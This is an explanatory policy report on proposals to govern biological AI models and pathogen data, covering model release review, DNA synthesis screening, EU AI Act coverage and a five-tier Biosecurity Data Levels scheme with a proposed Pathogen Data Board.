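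Those measures would help with the cost of testing, but scientists would still lose access to the weights of restricted models. A scientist who can only send requests to a model can't inspect its weights to see how it works, and may not be able to adapt it to a new problem. This would affect few scientists if the restricted class stayed as small as Pannu expects. But with a fixed threshold of 10^23, more models would need a review each year as computing gets cheaper, even if most passed.

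Vague wording could also widen the rules. When the White House issued a new policy on risky pathogen research in July 2026, even some scientists who favoured tighter regulation feared its language would confuse people about what the government would fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

The rules would also restrict American scientists in ways that might not apply to scientists elsewhere. Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications describing biological models and found that 58% had at least one US author and 14% had at least one in China. US authors had worked on 18 of the 20 models that used the most computing. This made the United States a sensible place to start, and they urged other governments to adopt similar rules. But restricting an American model does little good if anyone can download an equally capable foreign one.

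### What she asked Congress to do

In her December 2025 testimony, Pannu made five recommendations:

- give CAISI the authority to define which biological models pose a risk to society
- fund CAISI to track LLMs, agents and robotic laboratories in biology
- have the White House science office write a framework for controlling sensitive biological data
- make sure the National Institutes of Health (NIH) covers AI-designed agents and toxins as it updates its laboratory safety rules
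- pass a law on gene synthesis

She wanted CAISI to reassess its list of dangerous capabilities at least every six months, which would be very fast for a government body. Congress has not yet passed a law giving CAISI this role. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in mid-November, reported that Congress had enacted no broad regulatory authority over AI. Its overview of federal action doesn't mention CAISI. It lists a bill to make biological datasets ready for use in AI models, which is only part of what Pannu wanted on data.

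Congress has many bills on biosecurity and AI to choose from, and *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), devotes a fifteen-page appendix to them. The three most prominent AI bills of late 2026 are the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act is closest to Pannu's proposal because it would require approval before an advanced model's release. But all three bills target frontier AI, and whether they cover a specialised DNA model depends on how they define "frontier". A definition based on 10^26 operations would leave out Evo 2, so a bill meant to cover biological models would need a separate criterion for them.

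The current safety guidelines are written as if a researcher deliberately chooses each genetic change. A generative model produces the design and may draw on anything in its training data, so Pannu recommended that the NIH specify when a human safety expert must check the result. The White House's July 2026 policy addresses part of this problem. It covers plans to make agents that fall under its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, including agents designed on a computer. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, described such research as "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

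The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including building a model that could design such an agent, unless a country or other entity of concern is involved. A federally funded laboratory therefore faces limits on making a dangerous agent designed by AI, but the developer of the model that designed it can still publish the weights.

### Would screening DNA orders be enough?

Some scientists would put the main safeguard at the step where someone turns a design into physical DNA. Bloomfield and colleagues attribute this argument to the protein designer David Baker and the geneticist George Church, who had themselves warned that people could misuse protein design. In this view, the information a biological model produces is harmless by itself, so governments should concentrate on DNA synthesis. Gene synthesis screening, in which DNA makers check their customers and the sequences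 they order, has a big advantage over model review because it works whichever model produced the design, including foreign models and those whose weights are already public.

Bloomfield and colleagues agreed that screening was necessary but argued that it was not sufficient. No country legally required it in 2024, and a capable attacker might get DNA without placing an order that anyone would flag. Current screening tools might also miss dangerous sequences designed by AI, according to a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, reported by the Congressional Research Service. A good enough biological model could therefore weaken the screening that Baker and Church would rely on.

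The government has done more on screening than on any other recommendation. The Biden administration issued a framework in April 2024 for buyers with federal research funding. Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The order also called for a legislative proposal to cover buyers without federal research funding.

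The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. NIST will set the standards and test the screening systems. Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals.

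*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes *Science*'s reporting that biosecurity researchers welcomed the policy with reservations. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought that it would make misuse harder but that the minimum length left a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only to new benchtop machines, although many are already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford wasn't sure NIST would get the money to do its part.

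Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would go further, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every supplier. The bills have unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA makers signed an open letter for mandatory screening in June 2026, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). DNA makers that already screen have a commercial reason to want a law, because they compete with firms that save money by not screening. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that a US law could also influence practice abroad, since foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

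Baker and Church have the better case for putting screening first. It covers more models, hinders research less and is closer to becoming law. But more than two years after the *Science* article, a privately funded buyer in the United States can still legally order from a company that doesn't screen. Until that changes, screening is not a reason to skip model review.

### The gap in European law

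The European Union's broad AI law, the AI Act, may not cover these models either. Melissa Hopkins, Pannu's colleague at the center, made this argument on her own in the 2025 article that gives ESM3's compute. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which its official guidelines describe as models that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. ESM3 easily exceeds the compute threshold, but it generates proteins, so a developer could reasonably conclude that the rules don't apply.

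Hopkins proposed two ways to close the gap. EU officials could declare that protein and DNA sequences count as language, or they could use a clause covering other models that competently perform a wide range of tasks. The first option relies heavily on a metaphor, and the guidelines elsewhere give "natural language" as an example. The second looks sounder for a model that handles the sequence, structure and function of proteins, although a sceptic could say that all the model's tasks are about proteins.

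Even if that argument succeeded, ESM3 would have to meet only the Act's basic documentation duties. The strict duties, such as safety evaluations and risk mitigation, apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations. ESM3 used 10^24, so the strict duties would apply only if officials designated it as having systemic risk. Europe would then have the power to review a model like this before release, but the review would not be automatic.

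### Using AI for defence

Pannu also wants governments to pay for AI that protects people from pandemics, because she doesn't expect companies to build enough of it on their own. There is little profit in preparing for an outbreak that may not come. She told Congress that AI could combine data from search queries, wastewater and wearable devices to spot an outbreak early. It could help manage emergency stockpiles and move patients to hospitals with free beds. It might also help engineers find better filter materials for reusable masks, help people fit the masks properly, and help inspectors check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

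In October 2026 Britain announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen its defences against biological threats, backed by up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Gronvall, too, would put more resources into vaccines and hospital readiness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

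Most of the uses on Pannu's list don't need a model that can design a virus, so her release rules would hardly affect them. Vaccine development is harder to separate from that ability. A model that predicts which variants will escape today's vaccines helps scientists prepare the next ones, but the center points out that a benchmark for this ability would also measure the model's value to an attacker. Pannu told Congress that if anyone builds a general model for designing working viruses, its developers may need to keep the code and weights private. Vaccine researchers would then have to apply for access.

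## Why does she want some pathogen data restricted, and how would it work?

Pannu also wants to intervene before anyone trains a model, by having governments control who can use a small amount of new data about dangerous viruses, because a biological model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. She made the case in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, February 2026), with Doni Bloomfield as first author and Pannu as senior author. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper for a workshop at the AI conference NeurIPS, explains the scheme in more detail.

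Plain genetic sequences are abundant. Pannu said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that GenBank, a public US archive, holds more than 40 petabytes of them, much of it poor in quality. Functional data, which links a sequence to what it does, is far scarcer because producing it takes laboratory work, money and expertise. An attacker can rent computing power and download code, but can't easily make such data. Once someone publishes it, nobody can recall it. Pannu said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but not through anonymous downloads that no one can track.

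She also turned to data because she had come to doubt that security rules for models would work. Academics build on one another's open models, and in the interview she called restricting them "a pretty intractable approach". Her emphasis has changed since the 2024 *Science* article, which called for a federal agency to restrict dangerous models. She argues that if the most hazardous data is controlled, most developers can keep publishing their weights.

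### What the Asilomar signatories endorsed

The proposal grew out of a summit in February 2025 that marked 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety principles for genetic engineering. Summit participants drafted statements called "entreaties", and the organisers published 27. Each needed at least 30 named supporters, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. More than 100 people signed the one on AI, Bromberg and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology* (2025).

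Bloomfield and colleagues say these people endorsed data controls. That is true, but the entreaty also proposed built-in safeguards for AI tools, screening that can catch AI-designed molecules, and confidential logging of orders for biological molecules, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The proposal closest to Pannu's scheme is a tiered system of "data access levels". Despite the name, Rice University describes these as a way to sort AI models by risk, and adds that the tiers would not be sufficient by themselves. Many such safeguards still need developing or testing, according to the entreaty's abstract.

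The signatories therefore backed tiered access in principle, as one measure among several. They did not endorse the five levels or the federal board that Pannu and her co-authors proposed later. Axios obscured this distinction when it reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework for governing biological data. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist who signed the entreaty, more accurately describes it as a call for "a wide range of technical and policy interventions".

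### What models lose without viral data

The best evidence that training data matters comes from ESM3, a protein model. Its developers trained one version on their full dataset and another on the same data without viral proteins. The filtered version did noticeably worse on virus-related tasks.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that leaving out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, such as animals and plants) also weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses. Pannu called its performance on such tasks "effectively random". But Evo 2's developers never trained an unfiltered version for comparison, so some of the poor performance could be because viral tasks are harder. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the losses in both models but give no figures, so it is hard to judge how much safety the developers gained.

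When a model's weights and the excluded data are both public, other people can partly undo the exclusion, as with the original Evo. This is Pannu's main reason for controlling the data itself instead of relying on each developer to leave it out.

### The five levels

The Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) are named after laboratory biosafety levels (BSLs), but the two systems are otherwise unconnected, so work in a BSL-3 laboratory does not automatically produce BDL-3 data. A dataset's level depends on what an AI model could learn from it, and each level adds controls to those of the level below.

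| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | No restriction |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access: an account, usage logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics infect new hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accreditation of the user's identity |
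| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the specific use, in a secure platform |
| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural forms | Pre-screening, in a secure platform with the tightest monitoring |

Pannu guesses that 99% of biological data would fall under BDL-0 and that perhaps a few dozen laboratories or fewer produce data for the top two levels. She admits that nobody keeps track, particularly of private laboratories.

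The scheme would affect virologists more than the 99% figure suggests, because BDL-1 covers new sequences from any virus that infects an animal or plant. But opening an account is a small burden, and flu researchers already accept it. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that GISAID, a major database of flu virus sequences, requires users to register with an institutional email address and agree to its terms.

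All the restricted levels concern viruses, so data on bacteria and toxins would stay open. This follows from Pannu's decision to put pandemics first. It is less clear why the upper levels cover diseases of people and animals but not crops, because her definition of high-consequence risk includes plant pandemics.

### How one researcher would use the system

Suppose a virologist wants to study how changes in a human virus affect immunity, to improve a vaccine. Before collecting any data, she answers questions in a simple classification tool, which puts her project at BDL-3. An oversight committee at her university must confirm or change that level by a fixed deadline. She then stores the results in a trusted research environment, a secure computing platform where approved researchers can work on the data.

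Later she wants to train a model on her own results combined with those of other laboratories. She applies for access, proves her identity, describes the project and signs an agreement not to use the data for anything else. Once approved, she sends her code to the platform, where it runs beside the data. The platform accepts no incoming internet connections and can log every job.

When the work is finished, the researcher asks to take a summary of the results and the trained model off the platform. A human checker releases the summary after confirming it contains nothing hazardous, but keeps the model on the platform, where she can still use it, because its weights could carry what it learned from the restricted data. She thinks the committee rated the data too high, so she appeals to an independent body. If she wins, she may be able to publish the model. Bloomfield and colleagues would allow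 appeals over classification and access, but it is unclear whether she could also challenge the checker's decision directly.

Health researchers already work this way through England's OpenSAFELY, set up in 2020, which lets them analyse clinical data without seeing the private records. According to Pannu, it covers 95% of the UK population. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such platforms are unproven for large AI training runs, which need far more computing power. They want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. Pannu would have universities or large collaborations build the platforms to government standards, because many researchers have disliked the ones that governments run.

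Some of the proposed security would be hard to implement. For the upper levels, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hardware that hides data even from the platform's administrators, but they say that doing so durably "may be very difficult or impossible". They also suggest recognising users by how they type, which requires months of tracking each person. Accounts, logs and checks on outputs would probably provide most of the benefit without either measure.

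Pannu thinks researchers might come to like the platforms anyway, because they would find related datasets in one place. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a policy memo for the research consortium EBRC, Judd (2026) describes US biological data as "highly siloed" and argues that this holds back research and national security.

### The Pathogen Data Board

Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write exact rules for which virus families, properties and amounts of data belong at each of the five levels. The Board would also review the most worrying projects itself. Bloomfield and colleagues based the Board's design on four principles, each of which responds to a failure in earlier research oversight.

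They want clear rules because the "reasonably anticipated" standard in US dual-use policy left too much to local judgment. Ethics boards for human studies have a similar weakness, since their members often have to weigh the risks and benefits of research far outside their fields. Yet the definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all start with data "reasonably anticipated" to let an AI system learn something. The scheme therefore has the fault it is meant to fix, and the Board would have to remove it. That will not be easy, because predicting what a future model will learn from a dataset may be harder than predicting the result of an experiment.

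A neutral arbiter is needed because the NIH, the world's largest funder of basic research, has also run much of the oversight of that research. It has left many decisions to committees at the institutions it funds. An independent Board would separate funding from oversight. Some self-regulation would remain, since researchers would first classify their own data and a university committee could check it.

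The guaranteed timelines and appeals are meant to avoid problems with how the NIH handles requests for human genetic data. Its committees can take months to consider a request, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues do not say how long the timelines should be.

Finally, the rules would apply to all scientists, whoever funds them. This would close a gap in oversight of private laboratories, as the 2024 *Science* article proposed doing for models. Covering everyone would take an act of Congress. If Congress is slow, Bloomfield and colleagues want the NIH to write the first version, as it did for biosafety in the 1970s. They accept that NIH rules alone would be undesirable, because private laboratories would still be exempt.

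### When plain sequences are enough

The case for the upper levels rests on the assumption that functional data does the most to make a model dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues reason that cells and whole organisms are too complex for a model to work out from a genetic sequence alone how well a virus spreads. The ESM3 and Evo 2 results do not test this, because the developers left out broad classes of viral data, most of which would fall under BDL-1 and is already public. The evidence is therefore strongest for BDL-1, the level with the lightest controls, and the case for the strictest levels is still mostly theoretical.

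Bloomfield and colleagues point out that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without functional data, and they say the framework would need revising if large models can generalise well enough from sequences. They call the levels hypotheses and ask for systematic tests of what models lose when developers remove particular kinds of data. Governments should pay for those tests before making BDL-3 and BDL-4 mandatory, since the results could change which data belongs in those levels. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a 2025 review, reports that some experts doubt that leaving out pathogen data limits models much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

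The rules would apply only to new data. NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI Bio Capabilities* (2024) warned that pathogen data was already too widely available, and too useful, to control easily. Pannu and Yassif agree that trying to remove it from the internet would be futile. They expect the most important data to come later, and Pannu points to planned spending by the OpenAI Foundation and by Biohub, where she also works, and to the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to train AI on large scientific datasets. The National Academies committee also thought biological tools would keep needing large datasets.

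That assumption seems reasonable, but it may not stay true for long. Pannu and colleagues warned in their 2025 paper on capabilities that AI-assisted and remotely operated laboratories could do more of the work of producing data. As that work gets cheaper, attackers have less need for other people's data. Restrictions would then only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, though the delay would still be useful if governments used it to improve vaccines and DNA screening.

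### If the rules had existed in January 2020

Controls could also slow scientists at the start of an outbreak. A University of Virginia academic who admires the framework worked through an example in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how it infected cells. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that functional data might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

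Pannu and her co-authors anticipated the problem. The *Science* article suggests that expert panels could lift restrictions during an outbreak, and the workshop paper proposes exempting data on any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing disease outbreak". But in January 2020, a decision would have been needed before anyone knew how serious the Covid-19 outbreak was, and perhaps before the panel had ever met.

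The damage would probably have been smaller than the example suggests. The genome would have been BDL-1 data, available to anyone with an account, and laboratories that already had approval could have continued their work. Everyone else would have faced delays, including the many scientists who switched to the new virus that month. Pannu also said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that the Chinese researcher who released the sequence never asked the government for approval, which is awkward for a system that requires permission.

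A better rule might lift the restrictions automatically when a health authority reports a new virus spreading among people, and require the Board to act to reinstate them. False alarms would then make some hazardous data permanently public. For a new virus already infecting people, that risk seems smaller than the risk of waiting for a committee to decide.

### Data from other countries

Bloomfield and colleagues say the framework can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules, because one public copy anywhere would defeat it. Pannu thinks China has as much reason as the United States to prevent a pandemic. She is probably right, but governments with the same interest can still disagree about secrecy and inspections. For now, it helps that the United States generates most of the data that would fall under the upper levels, according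 to the summary of the podcast *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026).

Poorer countries may also object that their laboratories could share samples from an outbreak and then struggle to access the data others produced from them. Experts interviewed by Carter and Butchello said that checks on who counts as a legitimate scientist tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions. The World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Any international version of the scheme would need to guarantee access for the countries that contribute.

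### Controlling the tools instead

In a January 2026 report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, Carter and Butchello proposed managing access to biological AI tools themselves. They sort tools into four risk levels. Anyone could download a tool at the lowest level. To download one at the highest, users would have to prove their identity and show that they needed it for a specific project.

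The checks are lighter when people use a model online, through the developer's own servers, instead of downloading it. For example, anyone could use a second-level tool online, but only identifiable, legitimate users could download it. Online access also lets the developer watch for unusual use, and it can help scientists who lack the computers or skills to run a model themselves.

This would cover dangerous models trained on data that is already public, which Pannu's scheme cannot. It would also involve far more people than those in the few dozen laboratories Pannu has in mind, including small academic teams that cannot afford to check users for years. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) adds that university promotion committees reward openly released software and would give little credit for a restricted tool. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) argues that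 developers can't tell which tools need managed access unless the threats are well defined.

The two proposals depend on each other. Pannu says that anyone who trains a model on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data should not release it publicly, because that would defeat the purpose of restricting the data. Her scheme therefore allows open release only for models trained without this data, and the rest would need controls like NTI's. Carter and Butchello note that a skilled person with enough computing power can rebuild a model from its code and training data. Keeping the weights private therefore achieves little if the developer publishes both.

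### From proposal to policy in 2026

In March 2026 Pannu described data controls as a new concept that she hoped policymakers would adopt. That month she and Bloomfield discussed two routes with Rozenshtein: conditions on NIH grants, which could start sooner, and a mandatory federal system, which could also cover private laboratories. In May, Judd's memo proposed managed access to many kinds of US biological data, including data from people and crops as well as pathogens. It presents access rules as a way to make American biotechnology more competitive, which may appeal to politicians who would resist a rule based on security alone.

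Managed access has also begun to spread outside government. Yassif praised CEPI, an international funder of vaccine research, for its work on managing access as it uses AI to speed up vaccine development. NTI planned to define its risk levels for models more precisely and build a platform with partners to show how the checks would work. Biohub could apply the BDLs to its own new datasets without waiting for Congress.
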